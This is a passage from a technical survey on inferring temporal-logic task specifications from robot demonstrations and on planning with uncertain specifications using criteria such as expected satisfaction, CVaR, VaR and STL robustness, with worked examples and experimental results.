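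Shah and colleagues calculate the likelihood by counting combinations of true and false clauses. A formula with N clauses allows 2^N combinations, and only one makes the whole formula true. With no other information, they treat the combinations as equally likely. A demonstration that satisfies two candidate formulas, with N and N′ clauses, therefore favours the first by a factor of 2^(N−N′). This follows Joshua Tenenbaum's size principle, in which a hypothesis that permits fewer observations gains more support from each one that fits.

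Each demonstration in which the plate comes before the fork doubles the odds that the clause "plate before fork" is part of the task. Five such demonstrations multiply the odds by 32, so a clause that started at 20 to 1 against would become more likely than not.

Shah and colleagues also tried a likelihood that ignores complexity and gives every satisfying demonstration the same probability, 1−ε. Under that likelihood, no number of plate-first demonstrations would change the odds that the order is a rule rather than a coincidence. The odds would stay at their prior value, like the weight on lava, until a demonstration put the fork first. In a simulated task where an agent had to visit four places in a fixed order, the likelihood based on complexity recovered more of the true formula. The other likelihood kept favouring simple formulas that fitted every demonstration and ruled out little.

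Counting clauses can mistake a habit for a rule, because it assumes that a teacher with no rule about plates and forks is equally likely to start with either. In the dinner-table data, six participants gave 71 demonstrations with eight pieces, and the only real ordering rule concerned the three dishes that have to be stacked. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* reports that the most likely formula under the tree prior included an extra rule, that the fork must precede the spoon, which only four demonstrations broke. Under the model's settings, one violation cancels roughly four conforming demonstrations, so the four violations would offset only about sixteen of the other 67, and the habit would still look like a rule.

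Shah and colleagues regard such extra ordering constraints as harmless because a robot that obeys them still performs the task correctly. That is true as long as obeying them takes no extra effort and doesn't conflict with anything else. A missing constraint is worse because the robot may then put the bowl down before the plate that belongs under it.

The count also overstates how restrictive long sequences are. The three stacked dishes form three ordered pairs, so each correct demonstration contributes a factor of 8, although a random order would be correct one time in six. A fixed sequence of all eight pieces has 28 ordered pairs, which gives a factor of about 268 million, but eight pieces can be ordered in only 40,320 ways.

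The program turns the prior and likelihood into a posterior by drawing 10,000 samples with a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which moves randomly between formulas and spends more time on the probable ones. The result is a list of distinct formulas, each with a probability. In the simulated tasks, this took 10 minutes with 5 demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50.

The later version of the method can also use unacceptable demonstrations. Such a demonstration hardly separates two candidate formulas that both reject it, because a formula with many clauses can fail in almost all of the 2^N combinations of true and false clauses, where N is the number of clauses. It is much stronger evidence when one candidate would have accepted it. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) uses the same template and likelihoods for a robot that learns interactively, where a teacher's assessments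 can supply the labels.

### How often would random actions succeed?

The probability of satisfying a formula by accident in the actual environment would be a better measure of how restrictive the formula is. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) bases its likelihood on this probability. Its specifications are sets of acceptable runs of a fixed length and can constrain the order of events.

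Let s be the probability that the demonstrator satisfies φ, and c the probability that uniformly random actions would. Many models of the demonstrator are consistent with a given s. The principle of maximum entropy selects the one that assumes least beyond it. In that model, the probability of a run is its probability under random actions, multiplied by s/c if the run satisfies φ and by (1−s)/(1−c) if it doesn't. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues estimate s as the share of the n demonstrations that satisfy φ, and arrive at a posterior approximately proportional to

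exp( n · [ s ln(s/c) + (1−s) ln((1−s)/(1−c)) ] ) if s ≥ c, and 0 otherwise.

The term in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If all the demonstrations satisfy φ, then s = 1 and the expression simplifies to (1/c)^n. With five successful demonstrations, this gives a factor of 32 if random actions satisfy φ half the time, and 100,000 if they satisfy it one time in ten. Counting clauses amounts to setting c = 2^(−N), whereas overlapping pairs don't inflate a c computed from the environment.

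Failed demonstrations also count as evidence, and they don't need labels. If one of the five runs fails the harder task, then s = 0.8 and the factor falls from 100,000 to about 900, which is still strong evidence that the demonstrator was attempting that task.

The test used a grid world where the robot was told in advance to reach a recharging tile and avoid lava. Five demonstrations were meant to convey one more requirement, that the robot dry off before recharging if it had stepped in water. The program found exactly this rule among 930 candidates in about 95 seconds. It computed c, the slow step, only 172 times because it used the implications between candidates.

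However, the program returns only the most probable specification, and averaging over the whole class remains future work. Its model of the demonstrator is also too optimistic when outcomes are random. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, point out that maximum entropy allows the demonstrator's choices to depend on future states, as if a person on a windy grid knew in advance when the wind would blow. They instead use causal entropy, which allows each choice to depend only on what has already happened.

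Neither method removes the need for a list of candidates. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) searches a far larger class, tasks described by finite automata. Formulas and automata are discrete, so the search can't follow a gradient as it can with reward weights, and nobody knows beforehand what the task requires the robot to remember. The algorithm provisionally labels certain runs as successes or failures, choosing labels that make the demonstrations more likely, and looks for small automata that agree with those labels. It maintains a belief over tasks and can identify a task from one or two demonstrations.

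### When the recording itself may be wrong

All these methods assume that the robot knows what happened in each demonstration. Fahim and colleagues drop this assumption. They group each recorded trace with all the traces that differ from it in at most k truth values. With two propositions, two time steps and k = 1, a group contains the recorded trace and the four traces that differ from it in one value. The learner then searches for the shortest formula that agrees with at least one trace from each group, apart from a permitted share of misclassified groups.

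In one test, the true rule was G((hot ∧ occupied) → X cooling), meaning that cooling must come on in the step after a room is hot and occupied. The method learned G(cooling → occupied) from three of four corrupted data sets. Fahim and colleagues acknowledge that this reverses the rule's direction, but they consider it closer to the truth than the output of an existing learner, which missed the temporal relationship. They call their results preliminary.

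The reversal would matter a great deal to a planner, because a controller that never turns the cooling on satisfies G(cooling → occupied) but breaks the true rule whenever someone sits in a hot room. The method returns a single formula without a probability, so the planner cannot hedge against that formula being wrong. The search is also biased toward short formulas, because it can pick whichever trace in each group fits one. A Bayesian treatment would weight the possible recordings by how likely each sensor fault is, and keep several formulas.

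### Requirements combine, rival hypotheses may not

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also argue for learning specifications instead of rewards. On their grid without the water, they used maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to learn a reward from the demonstrations. With a discount factor of 0.69, a robot that maximized this reward avoided the lava and recharged. When they removed one recharging tile from the map and kept the same reward and discount factor, the robot went through lava because that route now had a higher discounted sum. Adding a second reward for the drying rule would create more opportunities for such errors, since the robot's behavior would depend on the relative scale of the two rewards as well as on the discount factor.

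Specifications have no scales to adjust. If φ(ξ) is 1 for an acceptable run and 0 for any other, the conjunction of two specifications is

(φ_A ∧ φ_B)(ξ) = min( φ_A(ξ), φ_B(ξ) ).

A run scores 1 only if it satisfies both requirements, so no amount of recharging can make up for a step into lava. On any map where some policy is certain to satisfy both, every optimal policy is also certain to satisfy them.

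The guarantee holds only if the requirements are compatible, as they were in the experiment. It also gives no guidance after a failure. A robot that has recharged while wet has already scored 0 on the conjunction, so entering the lava can't lower its score.

More importantly, conjunction is right for requirements that all belong to the task, but the candidate formulas in a posterior are alternative descriptions of one task, and at most one of them is exactly right. If the candidates are compatible, a robot can still satisfy all of them and be safe whichever is true. In the two-place example, no run satisfies both φ2 and φ3, so the robot needs a rule for choosing which candidates to fail.

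### Four ways to satisfy a posterior

Shah and colleagues propose four such rules in their PUnS paper. Write P(φ) for the posterior probability of a formula and 1(φ) for the result of a run under it, +1 if the run satisfies φ and −1 otherwise. The robot maximizes one of these scores:

- Most likely: 1(φ*), where φ* is the formula with the highest probability.
- Maximum coverage: Σ 1(φ), which counts every candidate equally.
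- Expected satisfaction: Σ P(φ) · 1(φ), which weights each candidate by its probability.
- Chance constrained: the same weighted sum, but only over a set of the likeliest formulas whose probabilities add up to at least 1−δ. The rest have no influence.

Shah and colleagues recommend maximum coverage, which satisfies as many formulas as possible, when the formulas come from different experts. They consider expected satisfaction the natural choice for formulas inferred from demonstrations. The other two criteria drop unlikely formulas, which saves computation but makes the robot somewhat less cautious. Shah and colleagues suggest using them when a few formulas hold most of the probability and computing time is short.

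They call expected satisfaction "minimum regret", which is misleading. Decision theorists who minimize regret usually minimize a plan's largest shortfall under any of the hypotheses, whereas the PUnS rule maximizes an average. Subtracting each formula's best achievable score before averaging would lower every plan's total by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged. In the two-place example, where each formula is achievable on its own, plan A falls short by 2 under φ2 and plan AB falls short by 2 under φ3. Minimizing the largest regret therefore gives a tie, while the average does not:

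| Criterion | A: visit a only | AB: visit a, then b | Stay at the start | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely (φ1) | 1 | 1 | −1 | A or AB |
| Maximum coverage | 1 | 1 | −3 | A or AB |
| Expected satisfaction | 0.4 | 0.6 | −1 | AB |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.8 | AB |

The expected-satisfaction scores are the earlier totals of 0.7 and 0.8, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. A plan that satisfies formulas with total probability p scores 2p − 1, so the two plans score 0.4 and 0.6. If φ2 and φ3 were equally likely, the plans would tie, just as lava weights of +10 and −10 cancel when a robot plans with the average reward.

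"Chance constrained" is also a loose name, because δ doesn't limit the probability of failure. At δ = 0.1 the robot must keep all three formulas, since φ1 and φ2 together reach only 0.8, and it then chooses AB, which fails with probability 0.2. At δ = 0.2 it drops φ3, the only candidate that forbids anything, and treats b as entirely safe. None of the four criteria gives extra weight to the least favourable part of the posterior, unlike CVaR, which does this for rewards.

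### From formulas to an ordinary MDP

The scores above apply to whole runs, but standard planning algorithms need a reward for each state. Shah and colleagues therefore use formula progression, which rewrites a formula after each step into whatever remains to be satisfied. Once the robot has visited a, F a ∧ F b progresses to F b, and F a ∧ G ¬b progresses to G ¬b. Stepping onto b then turns F b into "true" and G ¬b into "false".

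Repeating this for every possible observation gives a finite automaton for each formula. Its states are the remaining formulas, and its transitions depend on the truth values of the propositions. Progression ends at "true", at "false", or at a purely safe formula such as G ¬b, which means the robot has achieved everything required and only has to keep avoiding b. The automaton is deterministic because Shah and colleagues allow only conjunctions of safe and co-safe formulas.

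They illustrate the next step with two formulas about a threat T0 and two waypoints, W1 and W2:

- ψ1 = G ¬T0 ∧ F W2 ∧ (¬W2 U W1), with probability 0.3. The robot must visit W1 before W2 and never enter T0.
- ψ2 = G ¬T0 ∧ F W2, with probability 0.7. The robot must visit W2 and never enter T0.

The automaton for ψ1 has four states and the one for ψ2 has three, so pairing them naively gives 12 combinations. Many of these can't occur. Any run that satisfies ψ1 also satisfies ψ2, for instance, so the robot never finds itself with ψ1 achieved and ψ2 failed. Starting from the initial pair and adding only the pairs that some observation leads to leaves five:

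| What has happened | Left of ψ1 | Left of ψ2 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | ψ1 | ψ2 | 0 |
| Visited W1 | G ¬T0 ∧ F W2 | G ¬T0 ∧ F W2 | 0 |
| Visited W1, then W2 | G ¬T0 | G ¬T0 | 1.0 |
| Visited W2 first | false | G ¬T0 | 0.4 |
| Entered T0 before finishing | false | false | −1.0 |

The last three states are terminal, and their rewards are the expected-satisfaction scores. For example, visiting W2 first earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Shah and colleagues then combine this joint automaton with the robot's surroundings to form a product MDP, whose states record where the robot is and what remains of every formula. Any algorithm for ordinary MDPs can plan in it, although in the worst case the automaton grows exponentially with the number of formulas.

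The product also speeds up learning. Only the environment is random, so after a robot places a fork successfully, it can calculate how that step would have changed the automaton from any other memory state. The robot can therefore use one physical action to update its estimates for every memory state.

The compiled MDP can lead to a different plan than the criteria when a candidate formula forbids something. The criteria score every unsatisfied formula as −1, but the compiled MDP scores an undecided formula as 0 and gives no reward until all the formulas have reached a final state. In the two-place example, if the robot waits at a, φ2 stays at F b forever, so plan A gets 0 instead of 0.4. AB is the better plan under either scoring. But suppose φ2 had probability 0.2 and φ3 had 0.3. Expected satisfaction would then be 0.6 for A and 0.4 for AB, while the compiled rewards, taken strictly, would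 be 0 for A and 0.4 for AB, so the robot would walk onto b. A deadline after which every unfinished "eventually" counts as failed would correct this.

### Overlapping candidates and conflicting ones

To compare the criteria, Shah and colleagues trained agents in a small world with a start in the centre and four corners, T0, W0, W1 and W2, each reachable from anywhere in one move. In their case 3, all three candidate formulas forbid T0, and each requires a visit to a different corner, W0 (probability 0.4), W1 (0.25) or W2 (0.35). A single run can satisfy all three. Under maximum coverage and expected satisfaction, the agent visited all three corners, in every possible order. Under the most-likely criterion, it always visited W0 and sometimes happened to visit the others. With a chance constraint of δ = 0.3, the compiler dropped the candidate for W1 because the other two have a combined probability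 of 0.75, so the agent always visited W0 and W2 but not necessarily W1.

In Case 4, the formulas conflict. Two of them, with probabilities 0.05 and 0.15, each require one of W0 and W1 and forbid W2, while the third, with probability 0.8, requires W2. Under maximum coverage, the agent visited W0 and W1 and avoided W2, satisfying two of the three formulas, whose combined probability is only 0.2. Under expected satisfaction, it went to W2, which scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

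Counting formulas equally makes some sense if each is a different expert's opinion. It is hard to defend for an inferred posterior, because the count depends on how finely the hypotheses happen to be divided. Splitting an unlikely formula into three slightly different versions would make it count three times.

### Setting the table

The main experiment again uses the task of setting a dinner table. Shah and colleagues had inferred posteriors from different numbers of demonstrations, and they chose the one from 30 because it had the most uncertainty about the true task. It contained 25 formulas, and the true one was only the fourth most probable. The robot chose which of the eight pieces to place next, and in simulation each attempt succeeded 80% of the time. The environment had 256 states (each piece is either in place or not) and the joint automaton had 3,025, so their product had 774,400.

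They trained a policy for each of four versions of the objective, using Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action by trial and error. The policies kept some randomness, so the robot could set the table in different orders. They then ran each policy 20 times on a real robot arm and 20,000 times in simulation:

| | Expected satisfaction | Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | Most likely |
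|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas included | 25 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Automaton states | 3,025 | 449 | 353 | 193 |
| Truly valid orders | 6,720 | 6,720 | 6,720 | 6,720 |
| Robot: successful runs | 20 | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| Robot: distinct orders | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Robot: violations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Simulation: successful runs | 19,997 | 19,995 | 19,987 | 9,920 |
| Simulation: distinct orders | 1,962 | 4,253 | 4,882 | 10,215 |
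| Simulation: violations | 3 | 5 | 13 | 10,080 |

The most likely formula lacked one of the true ordering constraints, and the robot failed about half the time when it planned with that formula alone. This is roughly the failure rate one would expect if the robot were equally likely to choose either order for one pair of dishes. Planning with a few more formulas almost eliminated the failures.

Shah and colleagues see a trade-off between computation, the risk of violations and what they call creativity, meaning the variety of ways the robot performs the task. With all 25 formulas, the robot used at most 1,962 of the 6,720 valid orders, because it also obeyed rules that existed only in the posterior. With three formulas, it used more than twice as many. The most-likely policy used 10,215 orders, but at least 3,495 of them must have been invalid, so the higher count doesn't show greater creativity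 in any useful sense. The difference between 3 and 5 violations in 20,000 runs could be luck; the difference between 3 and 13 probably isn't, but both rates are under one in a thousand.

The result for δ = 0.3 is the most informative. That version kept only the three most likely formulas, and the true one ranked fourth, so the robot planned without it. The robot still got the order right in all but 13 runs, apparently because the three formulas together covered the constraints on the stacked dishes. In his doctoral thesis, *Interactive Robot Training for Complex Tasks*, Shah (2021) likewise attributes the low error rate to satisfying a maximal subset of the candidate formulas at once.

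The robot can only be safe in this way when the candidate formulas are compatible. In the dinner-table task they largely were. For example, a robot unsure whether the fork must precede the spoon can put the fork down first. Finishing the table also settles every ordering question, so no formula was left undecided. The evidence comes from one task and one posterior, produced by a method that tends to add ordering requirements based on orders people happened to follow. The experiment didn't include a choice like the one at b, where one plausible formula requires what another forbids and the robot has to risk being wrong.

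## Tail risk when a formula is either satisfied or failed

Borrowing CVaR from the reward methods and taking it over the candidate formulas does not make PUnS more cautious when the robot follows a fixed plan in a deterministic environment. The plan that satisfies formulas with the greatest total posterior probability also has the best CVaR at every level α.

To see why, score each formula 1 if the plan satisfies it and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the total probability of the formulas that the plan satisfies. CVaR averages the scores over the worst 1−α share of the probability. The failed formulas, with total probability 1−p, fill that share first. If they take up all of it, the average is 0. Otherwise satisfied formulas make up the remainder, and

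CVaR_α = max( 0, 1 − (1−p)/(1−α) ).

This never falls as p rises. In the two-place example it gives:

| Plan | α = 0 (plain average) | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: visit a only | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| AB: visit a, then b | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Stay at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AB ranks first until α reaches 0.8. From there on, every plan ties at 0, including the one that never leaves the start. Raising α therefore never moves another plan ahead of AB. IRD's worst-case rule also ties every plan at 0, because no plan satisfies all three formulas. BROIL's mixture of average and CVaR breaks the tie for any λ above 0, but in favour of AB, since both terms rise with p.

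Rewards behave differently because losses vary in size, so the tail can include losses that the average doesn't show, as it did for the gray region. For a pass-or-fail plan, p determines the whole distribution of results.

### What the theorems on classification cover

Machine-learning researchers ran into this problem with classifiers, which label each input correctly or incorrectly. A classifier can be accurate on average but inaccurate on a minority of inputs, so several groups had tried to train classifiers to minimize the CVaR of the error. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Boosted CVaR Classification* that for deterministic classifiers this is no improvement on minimizing the average error. The CVaR of the error is the average error divided by the tail share, capped at 1, and subtracting it from 1 gives the formula above. They also proved that the two criteria select the same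 classifiers whenever the lowest achievable average error is below the tail share. In the two-place example the lowest achievable failure probability is 0.2, so the tie begins at α = 0.8.

The theorem is about classifiers, so applying it to temporal logic is an inference, though a simple one. Candidate formulas replace the inputs, their posterior probabilities replace the equal weights of the data points, and a plan replaces the classifier. The argument requires only that each result is 0 or 1 and that all failures count the same, so it would not hold if some failures were worse than others.

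Holland (2024), in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, shows that under right-or-wrong scoring, the classifiers with the lowest average error are also optimal for every quantile, including VaR. They are also optimal for entropic risk, which weights bad outcomes exponentially, and for distributionally robust optimization, which plans for the worst result when an adversary can move the probabilities within a fixed distance of the original ones. The last case matters for formulas because the posterior depends on debatable assumptions about demonstrators, so a robot might reasonably allow for errors in its probabilities. But if it measures the distance with an f-divergence (a family that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence), the plan that was best under the original posterior is still optimal.

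Some criteria avoid the collapse, but a cautious planner could use few of them. Holland examines the variantile, an asymmetric version of the variance, and finds that minimizing it selects either the most accurate classifiers available or the least accurate ones. A planner that penalizes variance can go wrong in the same way, because a plan that is certain to fail has zero variance. If the penalty that Liampas applied to sampled rewards is applied to verdicts, a plan scores p − k·p(1−p). With k = 6, plan AB scores −0.16 and staying at the start scores 0, so the planner would stay at the start.

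Holland also proves that two training methods, Flooding and SoftAD, can avoid the collapse. Flooding steers the average loss towards a chosen positive level instead of zero, and SoftAD does something similar more smoothly. But his proof concerns surrogate losses, the graded penalties that stand in for right-or-wrong error during training. If the loss only records whether the formula is satisfied or failed, Flooding with a target of 0.3 would rank plan A above plan AB because A's failure probability matches the target, which is hard to justify.

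A more promising exception, which Holland credits to Hu and colleagues, limits the adversary to changing the probabilities of a few hidden categories. For formulas, the categories might be two teachers, each with their own posterior. Suppose one plan satisfies formulas holding 0.9 of the posterior probability for one teacher and 0.5 for the other, while a second plan satisfies 0.65 for both. If the teachers count equally, the first plan has the better average, 0.7 against 0.65. If the adversary can shift all the weight onto either teacher, the second plan has the better worst case, 0.65 against 0.5. The collapse doesn't apply here because the satisfied share for each teacher can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, rather than being only 0 or 1.

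### A prohibition with a probability of 0.05

VaR retains even less information than CVaR. For a pass-or-fail plan, it is 1 if p is at least α and 0 otherwise. For example, a robot that must fetch a cup can either cross a rug or walk around it. One candidate formula, with probability 0.95, requires only that the robot fetch the cup, and the other, with probability 0.05, also requires it to stay off the rug.

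| Criterion | Cross the rug | Walk around |
|---|---|---|
| Expected satisfaction | 0.95 | 1 |
| CVaR at α = 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 |
| VaR at α = 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

VaR doesn't distinguish the routes, because both satisfy formulas that hold at least 0.9 of the probability. The chance-constrained rule doesn't either, because it drops the prohibition before planning begins. Under either rule, a robot that breaks ties by distance will take the route over the rug if it is a little shorter, so both rules are less careful here than a plain average.

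VaR and the chance-constrained rule differ slightly. Suppose one formula has probability 0.85 and three separate prohibitions have probability 0.05 each. VaR at α = 0.9 lets the robot break any two of the prohibitions, whereas the chance-constrained rule at δ = 0.1 drops two specific prohibitions and still penalizes the robot for breaking the third. Both have the weakness that led Brown and colleagues to reject VaR as an objective.

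CVaR is the usual remedy, but when a formula is either satisfied or failed, it depends only on an outlier's probability. If we add a third candidate, with probability 0.06, that requires the robot to cross the rug, and reduce the first candidate's probability to 0.89, then crossing satisfies candidates with a total probability of 0.95, and walking around satisfies candidates with a total of 0.94. Expected satisfaction and CVaR therefore both favor crossing, even if the rug is an heirloom, because a score of 0 or 1 doesn't measure how bad a failure is.

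### Tossing a coin between two plans

When outcomes are random, each formula has a probability of being satisfied, rather than being simply satisfied or failed. The randomness may come from the environment, as with a door that sometimes jams, or from the robot itself. Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin to choose between plans A and AB. It then satisfies φ1 for certain, and φ2 and φ3 with probability 0.5 each. At α = 0.75, CVaR averages these satisfaction probabilities over the worst quarter of the posterior. Since φ2 and φ3 together hold half of the posterior probability, they fill that quarter, and the CVaR is 0.5, compared with 0.2 for plan AB alone.

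Zhai and colleagues use the same method. They imagine five classifiers, each 90% accurate, no two of which are wrong on the same input. Each classifier alone is wrong on all of its worst tenth of inputs, so the CVaR of its error is 1. Picking one of the five at random for each input keeps the average accuracy at 90% but limits the chance of an error on any input to one in five, so the CVaR falls to 0.2.

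CVaR is the lowest average score that an adversary can force by changing the probabilities of the formulas. The adversary may multiply each probability by up to 1/(1−α), which is 4 here, as long as the total remains 1. Against AB, it raises φ3 from 0.2 to 0.8, and AB then satisfies only the remaining 0.2. Against the fair coin, its best option is to move all the probability onto φ2 and φ3, which gives the coin a score of 0.5. No policy can score higher, because the adversary can put half of the weight on each of φ2 and φ3, and a single run satisfies at most one of them. The fair coin is therefore the best policy by this measure. Zhai and colleagues turn this game into a training method, in which the adversary reweights the inputs, the learner fits a new classifier to those weights, and a linear program then chooses the mixture of classifiers. On four benchmark datasets, the mixtures did better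 in the tail than deterministic training.

Statistical decision theory has long allowed this kind of randomization. In *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (2025), the decision maker can select a rule at random, and a rule that is best in the worst case can be such a selection. BROIL's randomized policies rely on it too. If BROIL's objective used the per-formula probabilities of the two-place example, the robot would toss the coin for any λ below 6/7 and choose AB above that.

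As with the factory's machines, the hedge works only if we average over the coin before looking for bad cases. In a single run, the robot fails if φ2 is right and the coin chooses A (probability 0.15), or if φ3 is right and the coin chooses AB (probability 0.1). These add up to 0.25, exactly the worst quarter, so the CVaR of the realized result is 0:

| Policy | Expected satisfaction | CVaR over per-formula probabilities | CVaR over formula and run together |
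|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| AB | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fair coin | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |

The two versions rank AB and the coin in opposite orders. When CVaR is taken over the formula and the run together, each outcome is either a pass or a fail, and the total probability of a pass is the expected satisfaction. CVaR then collapses again to a function of expected satisfaction alone, however random the environment or the policy is.

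### Should the tail include luck?

*A Composite Risk Measure Framework for Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2015) gives a general way to describe such choices. It applies an inner risk measure to the randomness in outcomes under a given hypothesis, and an outer one to the uncertainty about the hypothesis. The per-formula version of CVaR uses the mean as the inner measure and CVaR as the outer one.

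Taking the CVaR over the formulas alone has the advantage of separating doubt about the task from bad luck. The jamming door and the uncertain instruction both give an expected satisfaction of 0.8, and when the CVaR at α = 0.75 is taken over formulas and runs together, it is 0.2 for both. Taken over the formulas alone, it is 0.8 for the door, because the robot is sure of its task and succeeds four times in five, and 0.2 for the uncertain instruction. This distinction is useful when a robot will repeat a task a hundred times without feedback. If φ3 is right, a robot that always follows AB enters b a hundred times, while one that tosses a coin before each run enters it about fifty times.

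The argument is even stronger if the posterior describes a population of users instead of uncertainty about one person. If 30% of customers want b visited and 20% want it left alone, AB serves every customer in the first group and none in the second, while the coin gives everyone in both groups an even chance. Zhai and colleagues raise a similar concern about groups that a classifier serves badly.

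For a single run on behalf of one person, the coin is much harder to defend. It raises the chance of doing the wrong thing from 0.2 to 0.25. After the toss, the robot carries out either A or AB, and it could have chosen that plan without a coin. Worse, if the coin lands on AB, the robot has a plan with a CVaR of 0.2, while another toss has a CVaR of 0.5. By the criterion that justified the first toss, the robot should toss again, so it starts only if something commits it to accepting the result.

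A faulty door would have the same effect as a coin. If the door to b jammed half the time and the robot tried it only once, AB would satisfy φ2 in half of the runs and φ3 in the other half. Its per-formula CVaR would be 0.5, compared with 0.2 if the door worked. By this measure, the robot should prefer the faulty door, even though repairing it would raise expected satisfaction from 0.75 to 0.8.

Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022), in *RASR*, compare similar objectives for a robot that is unsure of the transition probabilities. They argue that methods that guard against model errors but are neutral about chance can misrepresent what people want and make the computation needlessly hard. They also note that many risk-averse formulations require randomized policies. Their alternative applies a risk measure to chance within each model, then applies the same measure across models. With entropic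 risk, but not with CVaR or VaR, these two steps give the same answer as applying the measure once to both sources of uncertainty together. Combined with Holland's theorem, this means that a robot that applies entropic risk to both runs and formulas maximizes expected satisfaction, without even the ties that CVaR produces.

Including the policy's own randomness in the risk measure also removes the incentive to randomize in other settings. *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models* (2012) applies a conditional form of CVaR at each step of a control problem and proves that deterministic decision rules are then sufficient. For a robot doing one task for one person, it is usually better to measure risk over the realized result. Maximizing expected satisfaction then already gives the best CVaR, so anyone who wants more caution has to change how the formulas are scored.

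### CVaR when the task is to reach a target

*Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Křetínský and Meggendorfer, 2018) applies CVaR to realized runs in a similar problem called weighted reachability. Some states of an MDP are targets, each with a value, and a run earns the value of the first target it reaches, or 0 if it reaches none. With one target worth 1, a run either succeeds or fails, so maximizing CVaR again amounts to maximizing the probability of success. When targets have different values, the policy that maximizes CVaR may not maximize the average value.

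Their main example is a choice between a safe action that always earns 5 and a gamble that earns 9 on average but 0 in its worst 5% of outcomes. At that level (α = 0.95 in the notation used here), tossing a coin to choose between them has a CVaR of 0, although the average of the two CVaRs is 2.5. At α = 0.8, each action has a CVaR of 5, and every mixture of the two has a lower CVaR. They prove that a mixture of strategies never has a better CVaR than the best strategy in it, and that a deterministic memoryless strategy is enough if CVaR is the only requirement.

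Randomization becomes useful again when there are two requirements. If the average must be at least 6 and the CVaR at least 2 at α = 0.95, neither action qualifies alone, because the safe one has too low an average and the gamble too low a CVaR. Choosing the safe action with probability 0.75 and the gamble otherwise gives an average of 6 and a CVaR of 2.5. So even someone who judges the robot by realized results may have to accept a random choice if they also require a minimum average.

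The product MDP from PUnS fits this framework, since it gives a reward at terminal states. A CVaR algorithm run on it would guard against a gripper that drops things, but not against having misunderstood the instructions, because the terminal rewards are already averages over the formulas. In the two-place example with scores of 0 and 1, every run of AB receives 0.8, so AB has a CVaR of 0.8 at every level.

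### Measuring how well a run satisfies a formula

Signal temporal logic (STL) can also give each run a graded score, called robustness, instead of just a verdict. Its formulas are built from numerical conditions such as "the distance to b is less than 1 metre". Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015) give the scoring rules in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*. A condition f(s) < d scores d − f(s), the margin by which it holds. "And" takes the lower of two scores and "or" the higher. "Always" takes the lowest score over the time period, and "eventually" the highest. A positive score means that the run satisfies the formula, a negative one means that it doesn't, and the size indicates how much the run would have to change to reverse the verdict. In their navigation example, a path through the middle of the required regions scores 0.3, and one that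 only clips a corner scores 0.05.

Jones and colleagues compare maximizing average robustness with maximizing the probability of satisfaction, for a single known formula. If no policy can satisfy the formula, all policies tie at a probability of 0 and the choice between them is arbitrary, much as CVaR produces ties at a strict level. Robustness still measures how close a policy comes to satisfying the formula. In two simulated case studies, learning from robustness also did better on both measures when training was short.

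Graded scores give CVaR something to work with. For each candidate formula, compute the robustness of the run, then average over the worst 1−α share of the posterior. Let a and b in the two-place example be discs with a radius of 1 metre and centres well apart, and let every plan pass through the centre of a. Plan A never comes within 3 metres of the centre of b. Plan AB goes to the centre, and a new plan stops exactly on the edge of b:

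| Plan | φ1 (0.5) | φ2 (0.3) | φ3 (0.2) | Average | CVaR at α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: visit a only | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0.1 | −2 |
| AB: visit a, then b | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Visit a, stop at the edge of b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

AB still has the better average, but the edge now has the better CVaR. The collapse no longer occurs, and the planner no longer needs to flip a coin. Whether the compromise makes sense depends on why people care about b. If b is a patch of wet paint, brushing the edge does far less damage than walking through the middle. If the robot has to press a button at the centre of b, stopping at the edge accomplishes nothing. Robustness treats a near miss as nearly a success, which is often right for clearances but seldom for tasks like pressing a button.

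Most research on risk in STL assumes that the formula is known and the robot's state is uncertain. Tumova and colleagues describe a risk-based version of STL that places risk constraints on individual conditions when the state is random. In *Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming*, Han, Verhagen and colleagues (2026) plan for a robot that estimates its position from noisy measurements and represents its belief as a normal distribution. They replace the margin in each position condition with its VaR, which for a normal distribution is the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Requiring this VaR to be positive is the same as requiring the condition to hold with at least a chosen probability. In simulation, the robot made detours to places where its sensors worked better, without being told to explore.

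CVaR could replace VaR here with little change. If the robot's belief about its margin is a normal distribution with a mean of 1 metre and a standard deviation of 0.4 metres, the VaR at the 5% level is about 0.34 metres and the CVaR about 0.17. Both are the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, so switching to CVaR only requires a wider margin. A posterior over formulas has no such regular shape, so the two measures can differ much more. Han and colleagues also apply the risk limit to each condition at each time, then combine the conditions with the usual minimum and maximum. A 5% limit on each of twenty conditions doesn't keep the chance of breaking at least one to 5%.

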